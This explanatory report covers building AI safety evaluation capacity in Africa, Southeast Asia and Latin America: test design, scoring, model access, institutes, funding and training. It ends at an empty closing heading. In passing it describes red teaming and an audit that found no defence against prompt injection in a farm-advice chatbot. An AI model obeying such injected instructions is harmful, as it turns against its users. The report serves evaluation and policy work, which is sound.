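# Building AI safety evaluation capacity in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America

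## What a safety evaluation needs and where the evaluators are

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model or application to find out what harm it can do and whether its safeguards, the training or filters meant to prevent harmful output, work. AI companies test their own products before release. Since 2023, several governments have also opened AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. Universities, non-profit groups and commercial auditors do similar work. Most of the organisations able to do these evaluations are in a few rich countries, although people use AI systems almost everywhere. Efforts to build evaluation capacity in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America aim to give those regions the people, equipment, access and money to run the tests themselves.

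Frontier risks and deployment harms call for different tests and largely different experts. Frontier risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control, come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Deployment harms arise from how and where people use a system, as when a welfare algorithm wrongly excludes a family from support.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a Kenyan health department wants to offer parents a chatbot that answers questions about sick children in Swahili. A contractor has built it around a foreign company's large language model, adding instructions, a store of national treatment guidelines, and filters on inputs and outputs. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore AISI distinguishes the model from the finished product, which it calls the system, and warns that a model with a strong leaderboard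 score may still fail inside a product.

The evaluator starts by defining a harm precisely enough to measure. "Bad medical advice" is too vague. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises outside evaluators to decide first why they are testing, then exactly what they want to measure and what they will leave out. For the chatbot, the evaluator could measure how often answers omit the advice to go to a clinic at once when a question describes a danger sign, such as a fit or an inability to drink. The International Network also advises measuring each skill separately. A wrong answer here could come from poor medical knowledge or from poor Kiswahili, and asking the same questions in English would help to show which.

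An evaluation also needs test questions. The Network expects most evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Its guidance does not cover building new evaluations or red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful or faulty output from a system to find its weaknesses. This makes the guidance less useful to someone working in Kiswahili, who may find no public benchmark that fits.

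Translating an English benchmark is quick and lets the evaluator compare results between languages. But a translated question keeps the original's medicines, clinics and phrasing, whereas a parent in Nairobi may well mix Kiswahili and English in one message. Questions from local clinicians and parents are closer to real use but take longer to collect. Singapore AISI asks for test data that cover direct and indirect questions, innocent and malicious ones, and different kinds of user.

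Using more questions also makes the result more precise. If the questions are a random draw from real use and 90 of 100 answers pass, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is about six percentage points. With 1,000 questions and the same pass rate, it shrinks to about two points, but there are ten times as many answers to score.

The evaluator sends each question to a copy of the chatbot cut off from the live service, through the same filters and guidelines that a parent's question would meet, and stores every answer with the model version and settings. Comparing two chatbots may require wording the instructions the same way for both. To learn what a model is capable of, evaluators adjust the instructions until it performs as well as it can, a process known as capability elicitation. The Network warns that a test without this step can miss abilities the model has.

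A rater or an automated judge then scores the output. A rater is a person who labels each answer, for instance as safe or unsafe, and an automated judge is a second language model that does the same. The acceptability rate is the share of answers judged safe and relevant. Singapore AISI regards human scoring as the most reliable but hard to scale, and cautions that an automated judge can be inconsistent from run to run and may have the same biases as the system under test. That last risk is clear when the judge's Kiswahili is weak.

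An automated judge's errors can distort the acceptability rate, or cancel out and go unnoticed. In a hypothetical test, 100 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, so the true rate is 90 per cent. A judge that catches 60 of the unsafe answers and makes no other mistake gives a rate of 94 per cent. If it also flags 40 harmless answers as unsafe, the rate is 90 per cent, but 80 answers are mislabelled. The Network tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. They have to compare the labels answer by answer, not just the totals.

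The last step is the report. Singapore AISI suggests naming failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and retesting until they are gone, because an average is a poor guide where a single failure could kill a child. In other cases, evaluators can set the pass mark by comparing the system with an earlier version or with human staff. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian paper that favours openness about purpose and method, except for details that would help an attacker or contaminate later tests. Contamination happens when test items enter a model's training data, after which a good score proves little. The work continues after the report because the chatbot's behaviour may change whenever the company updates the underlying model.

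### What the steps require

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use the term evaluation infrastructure for everything such a test depends on: computing power, access to the model, test data, software, and the funding and agreements that keep these available over time. Trained people belong on the list as well. For the Kiswahili chatbot the needs look roughly like this:

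| Step | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Define the harm | Clinicians who know local practice; knowledge of local law; a buyer or regulator with a decision to make |
| Write or translate questions | Fluent writers; medical reviewers; examples of real questions, with personal details removed |
| Run the test | Access to the system; money for queries, or processors to run the model; testing software; an engineer |
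| Score the answers | Raters with both the language and the medical knowledge; an automated judge and a human-labelled sample to check it against |
| Report and repeat | Somebody who can do the statistics; freedom to publish; funds that outlast the first grant |

Software is the easiest item to obtain. Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, both come with many public benchmarks installed. Staff are much harder to find. In 2026 the American think tank IFP estimated that each technical employee at the US government's testing centre would cost about $350,000 a year with overheads, and that computing would cost only 8 per cent as much as staff and overheads. Washington salaries are a poor guide to those in Nairobi or Bogotá, but the proportions suggest that hardware is not always the main expense. Rich governments struggle to recruit too. According to *Regulating AI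 Agents* (2026), senior technical posts at the European Union's AI Office have base pay of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute, and private evaluation organisations pay even more.

Computing costs rise steeply for some frontier tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 research briefing in which the British institute cautioned that cheap tests can underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so an evaluator with little money can get a falsely reassuring result. Running a few hundred health questions costs far less, though the cost depends on the language. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and text in many lower-resource languages (those with little digital text and few datasets) breaks into more tokens than the same text in English.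 Adan and colleagues cite work by Solatorio and colleagues (2024) on these higher costs. Exchange rates make them worse because providers set prices in US dollars.

### Querying a model and looking inside it

Most evaluators can only send a model text and read its replies, typically through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This query access is enough to find out that a chatbot misses danger signs, but it gives little insight into the cause and no assurance about how the chatbot would answer questions that nobody thought to ask.

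Access to internals means having the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and being able to follow the intermediate calculations that lead to an answer. With this access, researchers can compute which inputs are likely to break a safeguard rather than guess. They can also retrain a copy of the model to see how easily the safeguard can be removed. Adan and colleagues, relying on work by Casper and colleagues (2024), hold that query access is insufficient for many rigorous audits. They also draw on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that sets open-ended query access as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal.

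Developers largely decide who gets which kind of access. Some publish their models' weights, so anyone with powerful enough processors can examine the models' internals. For closed models, an evaluator needs an agreement with the developer. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that its institute has such agreements with the major frontier developers, while a university group with an ordinary paid account has only the provider's terms of service. This difference may not matter much for the Kiswahili chatbot, since much of what could go wrong shows in its answers, but it matters more for frontier risks.

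### The institutes and their Network

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024). The British institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, with more emphasis on national security.

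The most often repeated figures about these institutes probably come from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Late in 2024 it found annual budgets of around $10 million, and staffs of 20 to 30 at the more established institutes. The budget figure is best read as a description of the institutes' first year. CSIS already treated Britain, at about £50 million a year, as an exception, and the gap has since grown. DSIT (2025) allotted the British institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. IFP estimates that CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, part of it a loan from another government fund. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

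The International Network began on 21 November 2024, when its ten founding members met in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members exchange methods and have run three joint testing exercises.

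The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members, according to both its founding mission statement (2024) and UK AISI's account of the members' meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. Some authors count eleven, including Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. The extra member probably comes from the Seoul Statement of May 2024, the Network's founding document, which Germany and Italy signed and Kenya did not. Replacing Kenya with Germany and Italy in today's list gives eleven. As CSIS recounts, the US government announced that September that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, and the two European countries never took up places of their own.

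A second disagreement is over the meaning of "Global South". Galdon Clavell and Magaard define it geographically, as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. By that definition, Kenya and Singapore are both Global South members. If the term means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, Kenya is the only one. Under either definition, Latin America has no member, and Southeast Asia's only member is Singapore, its richest state.

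The Network's membership did not change in 2026, but its declared audience widened. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Sierra Leone was the only African signatory, and the declaration contains no offer of Network membership.

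### The gap in audits, computing power and languages

Some evaluators work outside government institutes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published outside audits and assessments of AI systems already in use across the Global South and found fewer than twenty in ten years. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They compare this with a 2024 British government study that identified 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom. The comparison is uneven because it sets a count of published audits against a count of firms, many of which may never publish anything. Both researchers also work for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would gain if funders paid for more of them. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by a few missed reports.

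According to the United Nations Development Programme (2024), cited by Adan and colleagues, 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. The Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM, drawing on the Africa Data Centres Association and the World Economic Forum, reported in October 2026 that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people but an estimated 0.6 per cent of its data centre capacity, compared with nearly 45 per cent for the United States. Neither figure for Africa's computing directly measures its capacity for evaluation, since data centres host much besides AI and a tester in Accra can rent processors in Frankfurt. The figures do show that Africa depends on foreign computing, whose owners set the prices and conditions.

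A 2025 study reported by Capital FM found that major AI models support only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Four of them had consistent coverage: Amharic, Afrikaans, Malagasy and Swahili. The Kiswahili chatbot is therefore one of the easier cases. For most other African languages, both the model being tested and the automated judge would barely handle the language, so an evaluator would have to rely on human raters from the start.

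## The case for regional evaluators and the dispute over what they should test

A British or American team could hire translators and test more widely, so a shortage of local audits does not prove that Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America need their own evaluators. Supporters of regional evaluators respond that local people would find failures outsiders miss, that people exposed to a risk should help define it, and that a government unable to test a system has to trust somebody who can. They disagree much more among themselves about which harms the new evaluators should look for.

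### Detection

The detection argument starts with where safeguards are made. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes how people in the Global South often use language models off the shelf, with safety filters designed in English and checked on benchmarks in well-resourced languages. These filters may fail when users mix languages, such as Hindi and English, or discuss local religion and politics. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, makes a related complaint that TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, two widely used general benchmarks for language models, rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. Okolo would add tests such as Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

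Some of the failures are dangerous. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that a United Nations scientific panel highlighted machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides. Liz Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy.

Local knowledge can also matter for frontier risks. Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) records a panel at which Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discussed models that help cybercriminals. Scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and nearby countries already employ hundreds of thousands of people. Kraprayoon wanted tests to draw on experts who know how the gangs that run them operate and which tools they would adopt. A test built around a lone hacker might miss the help a scam centre wants most, such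 as a cloned voice or thousands of persuasive messages.

These examples make it plausible that tests written elsewhere miss things, but they don't show that local evaluators would catch them. A foreign team with a good translator and a local pharmacist might well have spotted the insecticide error, and a university group in Nairobi may know little about how herders in Turkana describe an illness. Settling this requires giving the same output to local people and outsiders and comparing what each group finds.

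### Legitimacy

Even if outsiders were perfect testers, somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that the debate should draw on expertise from all over the world because the risks of frontier AI reach everyone and the science of managing them is still young. Another reason it gives is that colonial states and later technology companies have repeatedly undermined African sovereignty. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, argues that countries are more likely to see an agreement as fair if they helped make it, and that wider participation leaves companies fewer places to escape regulation.

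At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, according to Orembo. Costa Rica's science minister said that the places with most of the AI infrastructure also produce most of the evidence about its risks. At the Brookings event, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that "AI safety" has no perfect translation in Spanish, and that Latin American bills usually treat it as a matter of limiting harm and protecting human rights.

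A state institute's weak point is that it represents a government, which may be the source of the harm. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Zimbabwe and in Uganda, where police say the cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. An institute answering to the government that uses these cameras would find it hard to test them honestly. Orembo proposes giving civil society groups a central place in any regional institute, because they often see harms from deployed systems before officials do.

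Having a say in definitions does not require a laboratory either. Kraprayoon told the Brookings audience that advanced technical facilities should not be a condition of joining the global discussion. On that view, legitimacy is a better argument for seats and votes than for building testing capacity, but a seat does not guarantee control over the tests.

### Independence

A health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe can trust the seller, rely on a foreign institute or run its own tests. Orembo argues that countries that can't run their own tests depend on evidence from elsewhere, which may tell them little about how the system behaves in their own languages and institutions. Richer governments have a similar worry. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says governments around the world do not want to depend on companies' claims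 or on classified American assessments. It reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, which left other governments dependent on someone else's assessment.

Many countries have weak capacity to test AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds that most are better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical safety and evaluation. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how AI was used in its own society.

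Local evaluators would not be fully independent either, since developers would still control their access to models. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, warned at the Brookings event that leading governments may restrict access further on national security grounds. Owners of domestic systems can also refuse access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access. Published model weights would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but would not give them access to state government systems like this one.

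### Frontier risks or deployment harms

Orembo accepts that deception, biological weapons and loss of human control are legitimate concerns. But she objects that the AI safety institutes concentrate on these frontier risks, while many of the harms Africans already face come from how AI is deployed. Her examples are credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal, any of which could involve a model that had passed every frontier test.

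She also argues that common safety measures assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers and a press able to expose failures. A company's transparency report, for example, may change nothing if no regulator or journalist will act on it.

Some critics go further. Okolo argues that discussions of AI safety have focused too much on speculative existential risks. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, told the Brookings panel that safety means controlling present damage, including the water and power that data centres consume. Neither argument shows that frontier risks are small. Harms that have already happened are easier to document than those that have not, but that is little help in deciding which the next evaluator should work on.

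Galdon Clavell and Magaard offer the most detailed evidence that deployed systems go unexamined. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but for most of them, little public information exists about whether they are in use, who runs them or how well they work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard contend that none of the new safety institutes has a mandate to monitor systems after release, measure their effects on people or hold anyone to account for harm. Northern institutes have the same limits, but their countries also have other forms of scrutiny.

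Part of this case is overstated. The two treat the International AI Safety Report as a product of the International Network and criticise its focus on frontier models. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw instead traces the report to the 2023 Bletchley summit and notes that it also covers labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power. Singapore's institute also publishes guidance on testing finished products. But testing before release cannot show what later happens to the people a system scores, and neither the report's wider coverage nor Singapore's guidance makes an institute responsible for finding out.

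Eticas's 2019–2020 audit of a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country shows what can go unnoticed. The system's model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, and local offices received alerts about those in the top 5 per cent. It predicted which children would enter a programme that separates them from their families, as about 3 in every 1,000 did. Its headline result was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who entered the programme above a randomly chosen child who did not.

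At the threshold for alerts, the model caught 73 per cent of these children. If the same rates held across all 3.9 million, the authorities would separate roughly 11,700 children. The system would flag 195,000, including about 8,500 of the 11,700, and would miss the other 3,200. Only about one in 23 flagged children would be separated. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean "94 per cent accurate" would badly misjudge what both an alert and the absence of one mean.

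Eticas also found that the developers chose separation as the target because the model could predict it best, although many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme. The model scored 16- and 17-year-olds even though its training data contained none. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. The institutions that commissioned the report received it in March 2020 and never published it, so outsiders cannot check these findings.

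No test for biological weapons or deception would have found these faults, which supports Orembo. The case gives less support to the detection argument. Eticas works across many countries, and it found the faults because an international funder wanted the inspection and secured broad access to the data. Local knowledge may have helped, but a lack of it had not been the obstacle.

### Why some southern researchers want more work on catastrophe

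Other researchers from the same regions think their governments pay too little attention to frontier risks. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries outside the United States, China and Europe also matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. Countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could host data centres for training advanced models. Some supply the workers whose ratings shape a model's behaviour during training, and some have developers able to turn an openly released model into a riskier one. Coalitions of Southern countries have influenced international rules on climate and patents, and could do the same for AI.

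Abungu and colleagues (2024) instead argue from exposure to harm: the same advance in AI could do more damage in many southern countries than in northern ones because of recurring armed conflict, weak courts and economies that depend on cheap labour. Domestic law would offer limited protection, since users could reach a banned model through a virtual private network and the computers running it might be abroad. The authors therefore urge governments to act while developers are still building the technology. They suggest expert study groups, national and regional policies, and coalitions to press companies and Western governments. They do not propose a testing laboratory, so their paper makes a stronger case for attention and diplomacy than for evaluators.

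African governments say little about such dangers. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with thirteen national AI strategies and the Union's own. They rated every strategy high on development and six of the thirteen national ones low on safety. When governments discussed risk, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs, and they seldom mentioned the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable models.

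The two acknowledge that public statements do not reliably show what governments do. Their findings are still compatible with Orembo's complaint, because safety institutes can work mainly on frontier risks while African governments talk mainly about deployment harms. The scam centres Kraprayoon discusses fit both agendas, since a more capable model would strengthen an existing local industry.

### Whether one team could do both

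If the two agendas need the same methods, a region could train one group of evaluators for both and end the dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports part of this argument by including bias, misinformation and privacy harms in AI safety, on the grounds that the field exists to prevent harm from AI. The paper also points out that much of the work to prevent such harm does not use engineering methods.

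Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in 3,555 research papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, the field that has produced most of the research on bias and exclusion. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Yet a language model classified 95.4 per cent of the papers as not engaging with the other field, and only 59 papers as trying to connect the two sets of problems. The first figure probably exaggerates the hostility between the fields, because it can include narrow technical papers that simply never mention the other field. The study was not about the Global South, and shared concerns do not mean that the fields share methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds interviews and participatory research better established in AI ethics than in AI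 safety, where people are more often a source of training signals than the subject of study.

The Eticas cases are a more direct test of the reply. An evaluator from a frontier laboratory would have known enough statistics to recognize that the 0.94 figure for the child-welfare model was misleading. The other findings required records of what happened to the children and an understanding of how the agency handled cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that auditing mostly requires attention to outcomes, rather than the access to model weights that frontier testers want.

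The overlap is larger with chatbots. Eticas assessed a system that gives agricultural advice to farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and found no structured defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in the text a model reads. Frontier evaluators look for the same weakness. The assessors also asked who would be responsible for bad advice when several organisations supplied the data, the models and the service, which cannot be determined with a benchmark. One team could therefore use many of the same skills on different products built on language models, but it would need different partners and records to examine a welfare or credit score.

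### Joining, building or adapting

Latin Americans who want to work on AI safety can join the field's institutions in the Global North, build their own in parallel, or adapt the North's methods. Researchers and governments in Africa and Southeast Asia face the same choices.

Joining may mean a fellowship at a northern laboratory or, for a government, a seat like Kenya's in the International Network. It is the quickest way to gain experienced colleagues and perhaps access to models. But people elsewhere have usually already chosen the research questions, and a researcher who leaves for London may not come back.

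Building in parallel responds most directly to the independence argument, and it costs the most. Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute and a set of benchmarks covering at least 25 African languages, and a proposed Brazilian institute would take the same approach. Some people extend the idea to computing. At the Brookings event, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies compared a country's need for secure computing power to its need for secure energy. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should build its own data centres and models, because chips improve so quickly that a new centre may be obsolete when it opens. Messenger RNA vaccines, which a few countries developed and many used, might be a better example to follow. These doubts are a weak objection to evaluation teams, which can rent computing power and do not need to train models that compete with the ones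 they test.

Adapting means reworking a northern method for local use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three Indian audits that applied the method of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 American study of commercial face analysis, to Indian faces and voices. Services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on these tests. Adapting suits the detection argument and saves evaluators from having to invent a method, but it only helps when the original method measures something relevant, since a bioweapons test translated into Portuguese will not reveal errors in a welfare algorithm.

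### Cost, duplication and borrowed tests

Some people doubt that poor countries should spend money on AI safety evaluation. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said in 2025 that Africans should not be talking about AI at all while the continent lacks electricity. They also describe a milder view, that AI safety is a luxury governments may reasonably postpone until they have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that dependence on foreign technology is growing. They add that the supposed choice between safety and development partly reflects technology companies' influence over what governments treat as urgent. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that money spent on evaluators would do more good than the same money spent on nurses.

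Specialists are also scarce. CSIS observed that by late 2024 the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and several other bodies were competing for the time of a small group of officials with some expertise in AI safety. More institutes would further divide these officials' time. Orembo concedes much of this. She thinks sophisticated evaluation bodies in each of Africa's 54 countries are unlikely to be feasible, and proposes one regional institute under the African Union. Kraprayoon reported similar reasoning in Southeast Asia, where states that could not staff a national institute were considering a shared network.

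Galdon Clavell and Magaard reject the diagnosis. They argue that too few funders require evaluation and pay for it, and that trained people will come once the money is available. They point to thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region that small teams completed on modest budgets. But they also attribute the low cost to what Eticas learned from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. A new team in Accra could use the published guide but would have to gain that experience itself.

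Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the CEPA article, argues against duplication. She warns that companies will face a confusing patchwork of tests if every government develops its own standards, and she says London is the best place for an independent review for now. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release. Granados Hernández held a Google public policy fellowship at CEPA, and Google is one of the companies that a patchwork would burden. Even Herbie Bradley, her main interviewee, who helped set up the British institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world.

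How far a foreign test can be trusted depends on what it measured. If British testers show that a model can write working malware, it can also do so in Jakarta, but safeguards that block such requests in English may still fail in Javanese. Results for a finished product are the least likely to apply elsewhere. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* cites a warning from three researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product built on a foundation model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. A ministry makes such changes when it adds its own instructions and documents to a chatbot.

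A government with few specialists could therefore use foreign findings about what frontier models can do, and assign its own specialists to local languages, adapted products and public systems. It would still have to trust a foreign institute's assessment of the most severe risks, and trust that the institute had looked for the dangers that matter most to the country's population.

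## What a capacity-building programme provides and what it costs

A government that wants specialists to check AI in local languages and public systems has to train, equip and keep them. Most programmes pay for some of this, but very few pay for all of it. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) counts skilled researchers, evidence about AI's local effects, testing platforms and red teaming as capacity. These depend on each other, because a trained evaluator needs a model to test and an unpaid team can make little use of free computing.

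### What practitioners lack

In February 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies and civil society groups, published *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, an analysis by Dias of assurance in developing economies. Assurance means checking whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. It includes safety evaluation as well as certification and audits of a company's procedures. The analysis draws on interviews with 20 practitioners working in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

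Adapting existing tests to local conditions is slow. BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, has no category for caste. To make an Indian version, evaluators had to go through its question templates by hand, have people check that the new templates made sense in India, machine-translate them into seven languages, have translators correct the results and devise new metrics before they could run an experiment.

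Money and skilled people are also scarce. Dias puts initial allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $36.5 million to $82 million for the Canadian, EU, British and American institutes in 2025. The highest figure, for the United States, is hard to reconcile with IFP's estimate of about $15 million for the American centre in 2026, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Many trained people also leave for better pay in richer countries.

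Some obstacles are legal or commercial, and more training would not remove them. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, uses costly cryptographic methods to test AI without breaking data protection laws, although Dias thinks anonymising the data could protect privacy just as well for a fraction of the price. Demand for assurance is weak because few developing countries require it. One interviewee said it is mainly bought by companies whose foreign clients must meet rules such as the EU's AI Act. Governments may also fear trade retaliation if they impose similar rules on American companies.

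Accounts from twenty people who do this work are good evidence of its difficulties, but they are less useful for deciding how much a poor country should spend on it.

### Courses, mentors and stipends

A short course can teach the vocabulary and basic methods of evaluation. Dias recommends open online courses where public money is scarce, because they cost little per student. But a course rarely gives students practice in designing a test and defending the result. Mentored research is meant to provide that practice.

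*Carreras con Impacto outreach results* describes a Latin American programme in which students work with mentors for at least ten hours a week over 14 weeks and finish with a product and a written report. Each student commits at least 140 hours, on a schedule that might be manageable alongside study or a job. One AI project reproduced a technique for breaking down a language model's internal workings, and another compared European and Latin American protection of biometric data. Both are useful training, but they don't give students practice in testing a product before a ministry buys it.

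Mentors are harder to provide than lectures. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. A region with only a few experienced evaluators could not come close to that ratio without mentors from abroad, who would bring their own research questions.

A stipend lets someone take part without another income. Its effect on who joins is uncertain. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) notes that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part unpaid, but the figure could easily be lower where fewer people have savings to live on. Stipends end with the fellowship, and most of the programmes Thomas-Walters examined last less than six months. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that more than 10 per cent of over 600 current and former fellows of nine fellowships had gone on to a second fellowship.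 They may have wanted more training, or there may have been no job for them.

### Computing credits and model access

Cloud companies and AI developers often give researchers credits, a prepaid balance for renting processors or querying a model. Credits let a team run an evaluation without buying hardware, but they don't cover the cost of raters or engineers. Credits for a closed model normally only let the team query it.

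Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the schemes that African evaluation projects had used. None of the commercial providers disclosed its terms on what researchers may publish, and none of the schemes offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles, and Google's expire at the end of each cycle. OpenAI and Anthropic grant access project by project, and researchers must reapply each time. A team that tests a chatbot this year may therefore be unable to test the updated version next year. Charitable grants can be steadier. The Hewlett Foundation, which funded one of the Ugandan projects, sometimes gives money for several years.

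Teams that use published model weights still need processors. According to Dias, renting them from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on how powerful they are. Dias estimates that evaluating a medium or large model takes at least four to eight high-end processors. That estimate is based on MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast machines run models, so it is only a rough guide to what a safety test requires.

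Dias cites Stanford's HELM to show how large a bill can become. This general evaluation from 2022 sent 17.4 million queries to 30 models. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took about 19,500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU). Queries have become much cheaper since then, and few new evaluators would attempt anything on that scale.

### Test data and shared tools

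A set of test questions in a local language can remain useful after the grant that paid for it ends, because other teams can reuse it on other models. It still needs updating, because slang and laws change and public questions may end up in models' training data. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, requires its grantees to publish them, which helps later evaluators but adds to that risk.

Poor labels can make even a large dataset unreliable. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, tested a speech recogniser on 6,910 recordings in Kikuyu, a Kenyan language. Of the 2,187 recordings with the worst error rates, 38.6 per cent had noisy or unclear reference transcripts. In many of these cases, the tester could be blaming the model for a transcriber's mistake. A budget for collecting data therefore has to cover checking it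 as well.

Shared software spares each team from writing its own. Besides the British and Singaporean tools, Dias lists free ones from Hugging Face and Anthropic, and an OECD catalogue of datasets and metrics. Unlike credits, free tools do not expire, although someone has to maintain them. The tools send the questions to the model and add up the scores, but the local team must still find out whether the questions matter to people in Jakarta and whether an automated judge interprets Javanese correctly.

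### Officials, standards bodies and a permanent team

Training for officials is usually the shortest part of a programme. In Indonesia, the non-profit AI Safety Asia gave directorate-level officials a two-day course on safety and governance, and those who carry out policy a four-day one. After four days, an official may be able to write a better contract or ask a vendor for the right evidence, but not run the test. Dias says the courses demonstrated that partnerships between government and civil society are essential, but reports no results from the courses. AI Safety Asia also contributed to the analysis.

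Many certification bodies in developing countries lack the staff and money to take on AI. They also have a limited understanding of ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for how an organisation should manage AI risks. Training in the standard would let local auditors check a hospital's procedures. This is worthwhile, but a hospital's chatbot can still miss a danger sign even if its procedures are excellent.

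A permanent team can repeat tests when a model changes and remember why the previous year's results were unusual. Wiaterek and colleagues want a standing African task force for this because plans for national AI governance commonly run to 12 or 24 months, and pooling experts would be quicker and cheaper. They would begin with a temporary working group of experts already on the continent. As national bodies matured, the task force would become a forum where those bodies exchange methods. Funders have supported permanent teams less than any other part of capacity building. All twelve African projects in Adan and colleagues' study relied on time-limited resources.

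### Labour and computing in one test

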